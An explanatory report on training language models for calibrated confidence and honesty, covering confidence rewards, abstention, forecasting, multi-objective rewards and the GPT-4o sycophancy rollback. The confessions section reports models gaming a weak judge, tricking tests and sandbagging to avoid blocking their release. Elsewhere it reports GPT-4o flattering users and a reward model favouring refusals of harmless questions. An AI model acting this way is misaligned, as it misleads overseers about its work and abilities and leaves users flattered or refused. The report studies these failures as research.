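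The experiment used one 7-billion-parameter model, and two of its four tests have only 30 problems each. Its result for reinforcement learning also conflicts with *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which reports that GRPO-type training makes a model's confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

### Which confidence, on which questions

Yaldiz and Yoon both measured confidence after the reasoning, but one used the probability of the answer token and the other used the confidence the model stated. The answer token repeats the conclusion already reached, while a stated confidence can also reflect the alternatives and doubts in the text. If the reasoning narrowly prefers one of two answers, the model may therefore give the answer token 99% probability but state a confidence of 70%.

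The good ranking that Li and colleagues found after reinforcement learning could also occur in a severely overconfident model. Suppose a model gives every right answer a probability of 99% and every wrong answer 97%. Sorting answers by probability would put every right answer above every wrong one, but the shop could not use the probabilities to decide whether a refund has less than a 10% chance of being wrong.

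A model's certainty does little harm on mathematics problems that it nearly always solves, but much more on the shop's damaged-order messages, where no training can make a model right more than 70% of the time. When a question is missing information, any definite answer is unjustified, however well the model reasons.

The loss of abstention on unanswerable questions seems to be mostly a side effect, because rewarding refusals on some of these questions restored it with only a modest drop in accuracy. When outcomes are random, accuracy and calibrated token probabilities still conflict, so a model that samples its answers would need to report its uncertainty separately.

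## Training experiments: rewarding calibration directly

Damani and colleagues proved that a single reward can favour both the answer most likely to be correct and calibrated confidence in it. The proof assumes the model has reached the optimum, so experiments are needed to test whether training gets close to that optimum without losing accuracy. On questions similar to the training data, small open models have mostly learned to give much better calibrated probabilities with little or no loss of accuracy. The improvement is smaller and less reliable on unfamiliar questions.

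### One training step in RLCR

Each RLCR training step starts with a question whose answer is known. The model writes out its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of what could be wrong with it, and a confidence between 0 and 1. A program checks the answer. The reward is correctness (1 or 0) minus the Brier loss. Four responses to the same question might score as follows:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Reward | Reward minus the group's mean |
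|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80% | 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 | +0.78 |
| Right | 30% | 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 | +0.33 |
| Wrong | 30% | 0 − 0.09 = −0.09 | −0.28 |
| Wrong | 80% | 0 − 0.64 = −0.64 | −0.83 |

The step makes the first two responses more likely and the last two less likely. It pushes the confident error down three times as hard as the hesitant one.

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, sampling 32 responses per question. Each question requires the model to combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model with the correctness reward alone.

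On test questions with both paragraphs present, the RLCR model answered 62.1% correctly and the comparison model 63.0%. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 3% for the RLCR model and 37% for the comparison model. The comparison model's ECE equals its error rate because it gave almost every answer a confidence near 100%.

The comparison somewhat favours RLCR, since nobody had trained the other model to state its confidence. The researchers got a number from it by adding a sentence to the end of its output. But most of the improvement came from the reward. Telling the other model to analyse its uncertainty first only lowered its ECE to 34%, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 9% even without the analysis.

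However, a model that stated 62% for every answer would also have an ECE near zero, with a Brier score of about 0.235. The RLCR model's Brier score was 0.21, so its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the other model. Even so, when the researchers sampled several answers to a question, weighting each vote by its stated confidence gave better accuracy than a simple majority.

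RLCR's accuracy also stayed within a point of ordinary correctness training when starting from Olmo 2 7B or Qwen3 8B, although Qwen3's ECE fell only from 36% to 23%.

One version of the model learned to imitate 500 uncertainty analyses by DeepSeek R1 before RLCR training on mathematics. This version was the best calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR. Most of this gap arose because the model often found the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

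### Training only the confidence

Another way to protect accuracy is to train only the model's stated confidence. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B Instruct answer trivia questions and then state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. They treated each answer as fixed and used the log score to reward the confidence. In RLCR, the log score can make it worthwhile to answer wrongly on purpose, but here the model has no such incentive because the training doesn't reward the choice of answer.

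On TriviaQA, ECE fell from 34.6% to 2.3% while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Before training, most of the model's confidence scores were 8 or above, and afterwards they covered much more of the scale. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.59 to 0.86. Leng and colleagues' PPO-M and PPO-C, which use preference scores instead of known answers, had ECEs of 33% and 36% on the same questions. Knowing the right answers therefore seems to matter a great deal for this kind of training.

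Bani-Harouni and colleagues started from a chat model, so their results don't show how well the method repairs overconfidence after correctness training. Damani and colleagues tried a similar method on a model already trained for correctness, using a Brier reward that acted only on the analysis and confidence. Accuracy was 62.0% and ECE fell to 8%, but right answers were barely more likely than wrong ones to have the higher confidence (0.53). Training for correctness and calibration together from the start gave more informative confidence.

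A separate model can also supply the confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to judge the correctness-trained model's answers, and it reached an ECE of 7% on HotpotQA. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a small classifier on their language model's internal activations, and it reached 1.9% on TriviaQA, slightly better than their own method. Because neither approach changes the answers, a developer can have calibrated confidence on familiar questions without giving up any accuracy. Training the answering model itself therefore has to be justified by other advantages, such as not having to run a second model.

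### Separate signals for answer and confidence

Ma and colleagues train answers and confidence together but reward each separately. The confidence reward rises as the stated confidence gets closer to a target. The target combines whether the response is correct with the share of correct answers among eight responses to the same question, because that share is a steadier signal than a single result.

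The team trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics with its thinking mode off and averaged the results over five benchmarks. With separate signals, accuracy was 60.8% and expected calibration error (ECE) was 12.8%. RLCR had 56.5% accuracy and 13.9% ECE. Using both rewards without separating the signals lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised ECE to 25.8%, which supports separating them in this setting.

RLCR scored 56.5% on accuracy. The model trained for correctness alone scored 57.4% when the researchers asked for its confidence and 60.4% when they read its confidence from token probabilities, so RLCR lost either 0.9 or 3.9 points. The separate signals appear to raise accuracy compared with the 57.4% score, but only roughly preserve it compared with the 60.4% score.

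RLCR lost the most accuracy relative to correctness training on hard tests. On the AIME 2024 competition, it scored 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for correctness training with stated confidence. On LiveCodeBench v5, a programming test, it scored 26.7%, compared with 32.0%. On the easier MATH-500, RLCR did as well as correctness training. This pattern could result from a weaker incentive to be right when confidence is low, even if accuracy and calibration don't conflict at the optimum.

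The confidence reward in the decoupled method uses the absolute distance from the target instead of the squared distance, so it isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose 70% of the model's answers to the shop's damaged-order messages are right, and the target gives equal weight to the group's accuracy and the individual answer's correctness. The target is then 85% for a right answer and 35% for a wrong one. If the model can't tell which answers are right, stating 85% gives the smallest average distance because that target is more common. Squaring the distance would make 70% the best confidence to state. The method may work well on mathematics because a model can often tell easy problems from hard ones, but it would favour overconfidence when outcomes are random.

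### Learning more from surprises

A model can also improve its predictions without any reward for calibration. In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ask a model after each attempt, but before checking it, whether the attempt will succeed. The model can predict success, predict failure or say it is unsure. Attempts whose outcome it predicts wrongly get extra weight in training, so unexpected successes and failures change the model more than those it predicted.

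This method doesn't directly reward accurate predictions. The predictions can still improve because the same network makes both the attempts and the predictions, so a change to one also affects the other. Zhang and colleagues present this as a motivation for the method and don't claim that it guarantees better predictions.

One experiment used Olmo 3 7B on science questions, with a self-distillation method as the starting point. When surprising attempts had 1.5 times the usual weight, average accuracy rose from 63.0% to 65.7%. Among attempts the model expected to succeed, the share that failed fell from 34.2% to 20.9% late in training.

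Two controls make the result less striking. Giving the extra weight to random attempts raised accuracy to 65.4%, so choosing surprising attempts explains little of the accuracy gain. Giving it to all failures lowered the failure share to 25.0%, which achieved about two-thirds of the full improvement. Predictions of success or failure are also too coarse for an ordinary calibration test.

### Paying for "I don't know"

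When a model states its confidence, someone else still has to decide whether to trust the answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to decide whether to answer or say "I don't know". A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. As with Kalai and colleagues' error penalty of 1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

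The researchers compared TruthRL with a two-level reward that gives 1 for right answers and −1 for everything else, including "I don't know". They averaged the results over four sets of factual questions. With retrieved documents to consult, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered nearly every question after training with the two-level reward but only 63% after TruthRL. Right answers made up 52.2% of all questions with the two-level reward and 44.4% with TruthRL, while wrong answers made up 47.7% and 18.8%.

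For every 100 questions, the model gave about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones. If the two versions differed only in which questions they declined, about 21% of the withheld answers would have been right. That is far below the 50% above which answering scores better on average than declining under this reward, so the change raised the model's score. A user who loses nothing from a wrong answer would still be better off with the other version.

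The loss of right answers was larger for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct without documents. It answered only 31.5% of the questions, and its right answers fell from 28.6% to 18.6%. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, Llama with documents answered 31% of the questions and got just under half of those right, so it would have scored slightly better by never answering.

Training also fixes the threshold. The refund shop needs at least 90% confidence, so a model that learned to answer above 50% would issue too many mistaken refunds. Learning one threshold doesn't teach a model much about finer degrees of certainty. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, then made it answer every question and state its confidence. Its ECE was 31%, only slightly better than after ordinary correctness training.

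### Forecasting events

A Brier reward suits forecasting particularly well because even the best forecaster can't be certain about most events. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 automatically generated ones. The model received news headlines from before the forecast date and output a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score. Training used each question only once, in chronological order, because on a second pass the model could have relied on a memorized outcome.

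On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the original model. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. ECE fell from 8.9% to 6.2%. OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, had a Brier score of 0.202 and an ECE of 9.3%. But averaging several forecasts usually improves the score, and a single forecast from another trained version scored 0.192, which was not significantly better than o1's score.

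Polymarket's prices did much better, with a Brier score of 0.151 and an ECE of 4.3%. Even so, after a small allowance for costs, simulated bets of one share per question earned $52 using the trained model's forecasts and $39 using o1's. A forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still pick up information that the price doesn't reflect.

The choice of algorithm also affected how extreme the forecasts were. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. In one case, the model wrote that it might be missing something and then gave a probability of 1. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation cut the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%, which fits Bereket and Leskovec's finding that this division causes overconfidence. But the model then sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish. Penalizing such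 text reduced the problem, and 13.1% of forecasts in that run were extreme.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests stopping training early to prevent extreme forecasts, which it treats as a likely sign that the model isn't searching and reasoning properly. In *FutureWorld* (2026), models search for information themselves before forecasting, and the training again uses a negative Brier reward. Their predictions improved over successive days of training.

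*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes another model, trained on tens of thousands of questions generated from news and rewarded for both accuracy and its Brier score. Nobody has yet tested whether its skill carries over to trading with real money or to tournaments against experts. The paper also points out that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalize that outcome. If an event with a 10% chance happens, training rewards whatever reasoning led to a high forecast, even if that reasoning was poor. Such accidents average out only over many questions.

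### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

The table shows how accuracy and calibration changed. The first figure in each pair is for ordinary correctness training, except for Rewarding Doubt and the forecaster, where it is for the model before training, and Prospective Hindsight, where it is for the same training without extra weights.

| Method and model | Test | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 37% → 3% |
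| Same model | Six unfamiliar datasets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 46% → 21% |
| RLCR on mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 26% → 10% |
| Same model | Five unfamiliar datasets | 52.5% → 50.9% | 49% → 25% |
| Rewarding Doubt, Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 63.1% → 63.1% | 34.6% → 2.3% |
| Same model | MedQA (unfamiliar) | 50.7% → 51.6% | 44.8% → 11.5% |
| Same model | CommonsenseQA (unfamiliar) | 68.6% → 71.6% | 28.2% → 29.3% |
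| Separate signals, Qwen3 8B | Five mathematics tests | 57.4% → 60.8% | 37.2% → 12.8% |
| Prospective Hindsight, Olmo 3 7B | Science questions | 63.0% → 65.7% | Not reported; failures among predicted successes 34.2% → 20.9% |
| TruthRL, Llama 3.1 8B with documents | Four factual datasets | 52.2% → 44.4% | Not reported; wrong answers 47.7% → 18.8% |
| Brier reward, 14B forecaster | Polymarket | Brier score 0.215 → 0.190 | 8.9% → 6.2% |

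RLCR roughly halved the calibration error on unfamiliar datasets, but the remaining ECE, above 20%, is still too high for decisions like the shop's. When the model gave several mutually exclusive answers to an unfamiliar question, their confidences often added up to more than 100%. Rewarding Doubt carried over well to medical questions but didn't lower ECE on common sense questions. On the common sense questions, though, the chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

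The separate models that judged fixed answers well on familiar questions did worse on unfamiliar ones. Damani and colleagues' second model had an ECE of 24% after HotpotQA training and 33% after mathematics training, compared with 21% and 25% for RLCR. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' classifier had an ECE of 21% on medical questions and 48% on common sense. This is the best evidence for building calibration into the answering model, although it comes from only a few datasets. Xu and colleagues recommend comparing the two approaches with the same data, models and computing power.

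Simpler fixes can fail in the same way. Antunes and colleagues built an open alternative to Jev for decisions within a single organization, such as routing court notices. The model has about 110 million trained parameters in its main network and returns a probability for each listed option. They trained it with proper scoring rules on public data and invented organizations, then fitted a temperature on synthetic questions.

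On other synthetic multiple-choice questions, the temperature lowered ECE from 18.8% to 3.3% by reducing average confidence from 86.5% to 69.8%, close to the model's accuracy of 67.8%. But on MASSIVE, a public set of short user requests, the same temperature raised log loss from 0.123 to 0.232 when the model chose among four options. The model was right on 95.6% of these requests, so the temperature probably made its confidence far too low.

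The model was better calibrated after the team continued training it on real legal documents and recalibrated it on similar ones. Its ECE on 9,092 test documents was 1.1%, compared with 5.3% for a conventional classifier based on word frequencies. However, the labels came from a language model already in use at the company, so the probabilities describe how often the new model agrees with the old one, which may be wrong.

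### Good scores without useful confidence

Some models reach a good score by using only a few confidence values. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a personal assistant, tripling the weight of surprising attempts reduced the share of predicted successes that failed from 5.3% to 2.5%, the lowest result for GRPO. But the model had begun to predict failure almost every time. Doubling the weight gave a slightly higher share, 3.1%, and more accurate predictions overall.

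Researchers disagree about whether RLCR has this problem. Ma and colleagues report that its stated confidence collapsed towards the extremes on mathematics, while Damani and colleagues found a wide spread of values on HotpotQA. Some HotpotQA questions had paragraphs missing, which may have taught the model to use intermediate values. The algorithm may also have contributed. Damani and colleagues removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, whereas Ma and colleagues kept it in their own method. If they also kept it for RLCR, it could have pushed the confidences towards the extremes.

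A model could also look calibrated by choosing easy questions. An honest forecaster's expected Brier penalty is 0.25 on a question with a 50% chance of success but only about 0.05 at 95%. The models in these experiments couldn't do this because the researchers chose the questions, but an assistant that picks its own tasks might.

An overconfident model can look well calibrated on an easy test. The model that Damani and colleagues trained for correctness stated 85% to 100% confidence on every dataset. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where it was right about 90% of the time, but it was just as confident on datasets where it was often wrong.

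None of these studies includes human ratings of the trained models among its main results, so they don't establish whether people would prefer the answers. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' assistant task, where doubling the weight of surprising attempts raised the average score by 7.2 points with GRPO. But GPT-4.1 simulated the user, and an automatic judge gave the scores.

A model trained with RLCR states its confidence in a separate field, which a developer could pass to other software without showing it to users. Abstentions are harder to hide from users, and in the study by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, refusing to answer lowered raters' quality scores more than any other fault. A model trained like TruthRL could therefore lose approval even as it makes fewer false claims.

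## Training runs that combine several targets

Developers rarely train a released model for a single target. They may want it to give answers users like, write code that passes tests and express uncertainty. They can add the rewards together, train for one target after another, or reward different parts of the output for different targets. For example, RLCR subtracts a Brier loss from a correctness reward, while Ma and colleagues apply the correctness and calibration signals to different tokens.

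### Adding rewards together

With two goals, the weighted sum is

reward = w × r₁(y) + (1 − w) × r₂(y)

where w is between 0 and 1. Take the earlier example of a hedged true answer with a preference score of 0.4 and a confident false one with 0.6. The developers add a truth reward of 1 or 0 with weight w. The true answer now earns 0.4(1 − w) + w and the false one 0.6(1 − w), so the true answer wins once w is above one-sixth.

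Each choice of w produces a different model. The trade-off curve, or Pareto front, is the set of models that cannot be improved on one goal without getting worse on another. Without a KL penalty, the best model for any pair of positive weights lies on this curve, because a model that did better on one goal and no worse on the other would have a higher weighted sum. If the model could also give a confident true answer that scored 0.6 on preference, no other answer would beat it at any weight, and the curve would shrink to a point. A long curve therefore indicates that at least the two rewards conflict at the optimum.

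Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, measured how much pairs of rewards disagree before any training on them. They took responses from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and counted how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order. Unrelated rewards would agree 50% of the time.

| Task | Goals | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant (HH-RLHF prompts) | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.0% |
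| Assistant (BeaverTails prompts) | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.1% |
| Assistant (BeaverTails prompts) | Humour and helpfulness | 35.6% |
| Assistant (HH-RLHF prompts) | Humour and helpfulness | 38.3% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Quality and faithfulness | 43.6% |

The last row matters most for the dispute about truthfulness. The quality model was trained on people's comparisons of summaries, and the faithfulness model gives lower scores to content that the post does not support. Their scores disagree slightly more often than they would by chance, so training for quality alone would probably make summaries a little less faithful. Lee and colleagues conclude that these goals barely conflict. When they replaced the quality model with a general-purpose preference model, agreement was 43.8%, and even separate models trained for each weighting differed only slightly.

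These figures come from reward models, which may measure the goals badly. For example, the harmlessness model used in training rewarded refusals to harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, while a second harmlessness model penalized them. Some of the apparent conflict with helpfulness on the HH-RLHF prompts therefore came from a faulty measure of harm.

Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, trains a single model to handle every weighting of the targets. The prompt states the weights ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful"), the reward is the sum of the target scores with those weights, and training focuses on the weightings where the model currently does worst. When asked which animals to hunt for fun, the model listed some if all the weight was on helpfulness and refused if it was all on harmlessness. Training took about 9 GPU hours, compared with 102 for eleven separate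 models. On BeaverTails, MAESTRO produced clearly better trade-off curves than the other methods. On summaries, its lead over the best rival was smaller than the variation between runs, as one would expect when the targets conflict little.

A weighted sum can also fail to select a compromise. Suppose one answer scores 1 on preference and 0 on truth, a second scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.4 on both. If the weights sum to 1, the third answer always totals 0.4 and one of the others always totals at least 0.5, so no weighting selects the third. A model that chooses between the first two at random, with equal probability, averages 0.5 on both goals, more than the third answer's 0.4, but it gives half the users a false answer.

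### Taking steps that help both goals

A method that needs no reward model comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. They start from DPO and give each goal its own winner in every pair of responses. Each goal then has its own loss and its own gradient, g₁ or g₂. The usual approach follows the weighted gradient g₀ = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂, which can improve one goal while making the other worse. Their method, RACO, corrects each step:

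1. It finds the mixture of g₁ and g₂ that most helps whichever goal the step would neglect.
2. It caps each goal's share of that mixture at the goal's weight, so a goal with a weight of 0.2 has a share of at most 0.2.
3. It rescales the capped mixture G to a fixed fraction c of the length of g₀ and adds it, which gives g₀ + c‖g₀‖ × G/‖G‖.

Without the cap, the correction tended to favour the goal that the developer cared about less.

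Chen and colleagues tested RACO on 92,858 pairs of summaries, with quality and conciseness as the goals. The goals conflicted in 60% of the pairs, where the better summary was also the longer one. When the goals had unequal weights, two other methods generally improved the more heavily weighted goal and worsened the other, while RACO improved both on Qwen3 4B. On Llama 3.1 8B with 80% of the weight on quality, only RACO improved conciseness as well as quality.

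For each goal, this test scores a pair as σ(ln p(winner) − ln p(loser)). When the goals have opposite winners, the two scores always add up to 1, so a gain on one is an equal loss on the other. The joint gain must therefore have come from the pairs on which the goals agree, and RACO did not remove the disagreement about the others.

RACO also produced better trade-off curves for quality against faithfulness and for helpfulness against harmlessness. In the helpfulness and harmlessness test, GPT-5.1 judged the answers with harmlessness as the priority, and RACO's win rate was below 50% in several comparisons. At high harmlessness weights, RACO's answers were slightly less harmless but much more helpful.

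Chen and colleagues prove that any point RACO converges to is also a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss, meaning that no small change would improve that loss to first order. The method therefore addresses conflict between objectives during training but does not remove conflict that exists at the optimum.

### Goals that should not be for sale

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one goal makes up for any loss on another. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that this trade-off is wrong when a goal should act as a constraint. One of their examples is a false answer that earns reward because the user finds it reassuring.

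Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 report on a reasoning model of that name, shows how this happens in practice. Of the responses that broke the company's safety policy, 87.8% still got 3 or more from the general reward model, on a scale with a top score of 5. A weighted average could therefore remain positive for a response that the model should never give. Microsoft AI replaced the average with two other procedures:

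- In a gated reward, a response that fails the more important test gets the minimum reward, whatever its other merits. The company uses this for safety.
- In a lexicographic reward, a less important score counts only when all the sampled responses to a prompt tie on the more important one. If one response breaks a word limit, the limit alone determines the update. If they all keep to it, quality does.

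The same report describes an honesty reward that combines correctness with confidence. A judge model compares each response with a reference answer, prepared in advance with a search engine, and assesses how confident the response sounds. The reward is highest for confident right answers, lowest for confident wrong ones, and neutral for "I don't know". A hedged right answer gets a smaller reward than a confident one, which discourages needless hedging.

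Microsoft AI doesn't publish the values, but an example shows what behavior such a reward encourages. Suppose right answers earn 1 if confident and 0.5 if hedged, wrong answers lose 1 if confident and 0.25 if hedged, and abstaining earns 0. If the model has probability p of being right, a confident answer earns 2p − 1 on average and a hedged one earns 0.75p − 0.25. The model therefore earns the most on average by abstaining when p is below about 33%, hedging between 33% and 60%, and answering confidently above 60%. This is a coarse form of calibration training within a run that mainly targets helpfulness and safety.

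It is unclear how well this worked. Human raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 49% of comparisons and Sonnet in 45%, and found the two about equally factual. Microsoft AI lists scores on TruthfulQA and LongFact as honesty results, but these benchmarks test whether statements are true, not whether confident statements are right more often than hedged ones. It gives no results for the same model trained without the honesty reward, so outsiders cannot tell what that reward contributed.

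### One stage after another

The Allen Institute trained Tülu 3 in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. Lambert says that companies now use "a shocking number of stages", with branches that they train separately and later merge.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports unusually detailed results for a sequence of training stages. The researchers trained Qwen3 base models first on preferences and then on several kinds of checkable task. The table tracks their 8-billion-parameter reasoning model through these stages. ArenaHard uses a GPT-4 model's judgments as a substitute for human preferences. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

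| After this stage | ArenaHard | IFEval | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Code (LiveCodeBench v6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 71.7 | 66.3 | 71.6 | 56.7 |
| RLHF | 89.9 | 45.5 | 75.1 | 67.3 |
| Instruction-following RL | 86.3 | 83.3 | 72.3 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics RL | 84.0 | 84.7 | 80.2 | 68.1 |
| Code RL | 85.4 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 71.0 |

Preference training helped with code and mathematics, although its prompts included neither. Wang and colleagues explain that it made the model less wordy and repetitive, which improved its reasoning within a limited length. They had left out mathematics prompts on purpose, because the reward model judged mathematics answers less reliably than a checker would. In an early run that included these prompts, the AIME 2025 score dropped by 2%.

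The same stage cut the IFEval score by 20.8 points. Wang and colleagues blame a reward model that favours qualities at odds with strict instructions, along with prompts that resembled the test's. Training on checkable instructions more than repaired the damage, but created a problem of its own. When the reward came only from the checker, a badly written summary earned full marks as long as it was under 300 words, and preference scores fell. For the reasoning models, the team therefore combined the two signals:

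reward = 1 + σ(preference score) if the response follows the instructions, and 0 otherwise

The preference score is relative to the other responses to the same prompt, so an average response that follows the instructions earns 1.5. This is another gated reward, since a high preference score can't make up for breaking the word limit.

After code RL, with only a software-engineering stage left, the model was 13.7 points above its starting point on ArenaHard and 16.8 on IFEval, so most of the damage came from temporary conflict during training. But its ArenaHard score had not returned to 89.9, and at that point all three models that the team trained were 2 to 5 points below their ArenaHard peaks. This gap could reflect a small conflict at the optimum, or a side effect of later stages that didn't reward preference at all. Some of it may be noise, which Wang and colleagues blame for most of the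 changes in preference and knowledge scores during the mathematics stage.

For the next version, *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, NVIDIA moved instruction following to the start because training on it could lower preference scores, while preference training with the new reward model hardly affected instruction following (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). With the earlier models, Wang and colleagues had found that putting instruction following before RLHF gave much worse results. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the company trained on all the main checkable tasks together to prevent losses on individual ones. It then trained on software engineering and finished with RLHF. Yang and colleagues say that the best order depends on how the particular model behaves. If so, losses caused by the order of the stages are weak evidence about whether the goals themselves are compatible.

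Careful ordering did not prevent every loss. Yang and colleagues report that some correctness training shortened the model's reasoning and could harm its mathematics, and that preference training could still cost some instruction following. They recovered such losses by distillation from earlier versions of the same model. The student writes a response, and each token gets the advantage

ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

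If the teacher gives a token a 50% probability and the student gives it 25%, the advantage is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. For mathematics, the teacher was the model before any reinforcement learning. Training the student to match this teacher raised its AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0, about the teacher's level, so the intervening stages had apparently lowered the score by about two points. On ArenaHard's hard prompts, distillation from all the teachers raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while RLHF reached 80.7 after 160 steps.

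Microsoft AI avoided a long training sequence by training three specialist models separately: one for science and competitive coding, one for agentic work, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned one model on answers from all three and finished with a short round of reinforcement learning for safety and style. The model slowly got worse at complex reasoning during that last round unless the team kept some science and coding problems in it. This decline looks like a side effect, since a small amount of reward for correctness was enough to prevent it.

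None of these developers lists a calibration measure among its main results, in line with Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's review of nine other releases. At NVIDIA, Wang and colleagues tracked a related measure, the model's entropy, which is low when the model concentrates its probability on a few next tokens. Entropy fell during instruction training, and they raised it again by sampling more randomly in later stages. They used it to keep training healthy and didn't compare the model's confidence with its accuracy. Both Nemotron-Cascade teams also used GRPO with division by the standard deviation and no KL penalty, which in theory both favour overconfidence. Their models may well be overconfident, but the reports don't show whether they are.

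### A separate reward for admitting faults

Separate rewards avoid the need to decide how much honesty is worth in units of preference. OpenAI researchers introduced one such method, called confessions, in December 2025. After the model has answered, a further prompt asks for a report that lists what a good answer should have done, whether the answer did it, and any doubts or judgement calls. The training then uses two rewards:

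- The answer earns its usual reward, whatever the confession contains.
- The confession earns a reward for honesty alone, even when it admits that the answer cheated.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why honest confessions should get more reward than false ones. If a coding problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling them, training on the answer favours the trick. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the judge half the time. But a model that cheated can show how it did so, and if the judge accepts such an admission more than half the time, admitting the trick gets more reward on average than denying it. This eases the problem that raters have with confident errors, because the judge only has to check a fault that the model has already pointed out.

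The team tested the idea by deliberately using a weak judge for both rewards. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that were not 12 words long. During training, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers, while the accuracy of the confessions it scored rose and eventually approached 100%.

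Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a later training run, using several kinds of misbehaviour that the training had not covered. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to say that this had made it fail an objective. When it had not misbehaved, training made little difference. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, where confessions seemed to get worse. In most of those cases, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't explain that it was trying to stay below a score that would have prevented its release.

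Confessions are a weaker remedy for overconfidence. Barak and colleagues found that models were more likely to miss a failure in their confession when they were confused than when they had broken a rule on purpose. A model that believes a false date doesn't know it has an error to confess. The confession also doesn't change the answer, so it doesn't help a user who reads only the answer. But the judge doesn't need to know the right answer, so OpenAI could add confessions to all its reinforcement learning, including tasks with no reference solution.

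### The recipes that worked

Developers mostly publish the recipes they kept. They mention failed attempts, such as Wang and colleagues' reversed order, only in passing and usually without figures. One success is enough to show that goals are compatible, so the Nemotron-Cascade results establish that a model can improve greatly on both preference and checkable instructions. The results don't show how often such attempts fail. They also don't show how much of the success came from the order of the stages, because the team changed the data and the reward models between versions as well.

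Researchers also can't report damage to a goal they didn't measure. The Tülu 3 team saw no harm to unrelated tasks from RLVR, but Kirichenko and colleagues found the loss of abstention by testing the versions the Allen Institute had released after each training stage.

NVIDIA has done the same for Nemotron-Cascade. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, follows seven versions of the 8-billion-parameter model, from the Qwen3 base through the RLHF and mathematics training stages to software engineering. Anyone could use those versions to measure calibration after each stage.

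## Measurements of released models

Most developers release only the final model from a run that mixed many rewards, not versions saved between training stages like those of Nemotron-Cascade. Outsiders can measure how the final model behaves but can seldom trace a fault to one part of its training. The developer may also struggle to do this, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

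According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company follows supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

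Each change had looked beneficial on its own. A weighted sum of rewards shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering reply 0.5 higher. If feedback has weight w, the candid reply wins as long as

0.3(1 − w) > 0.5w

which holds for w below 0.375. One change that moves 0.2 of the weight to user approval leaves the candid reply ahead. Two such changes bring w to 0.4, and the flattering reply wins.

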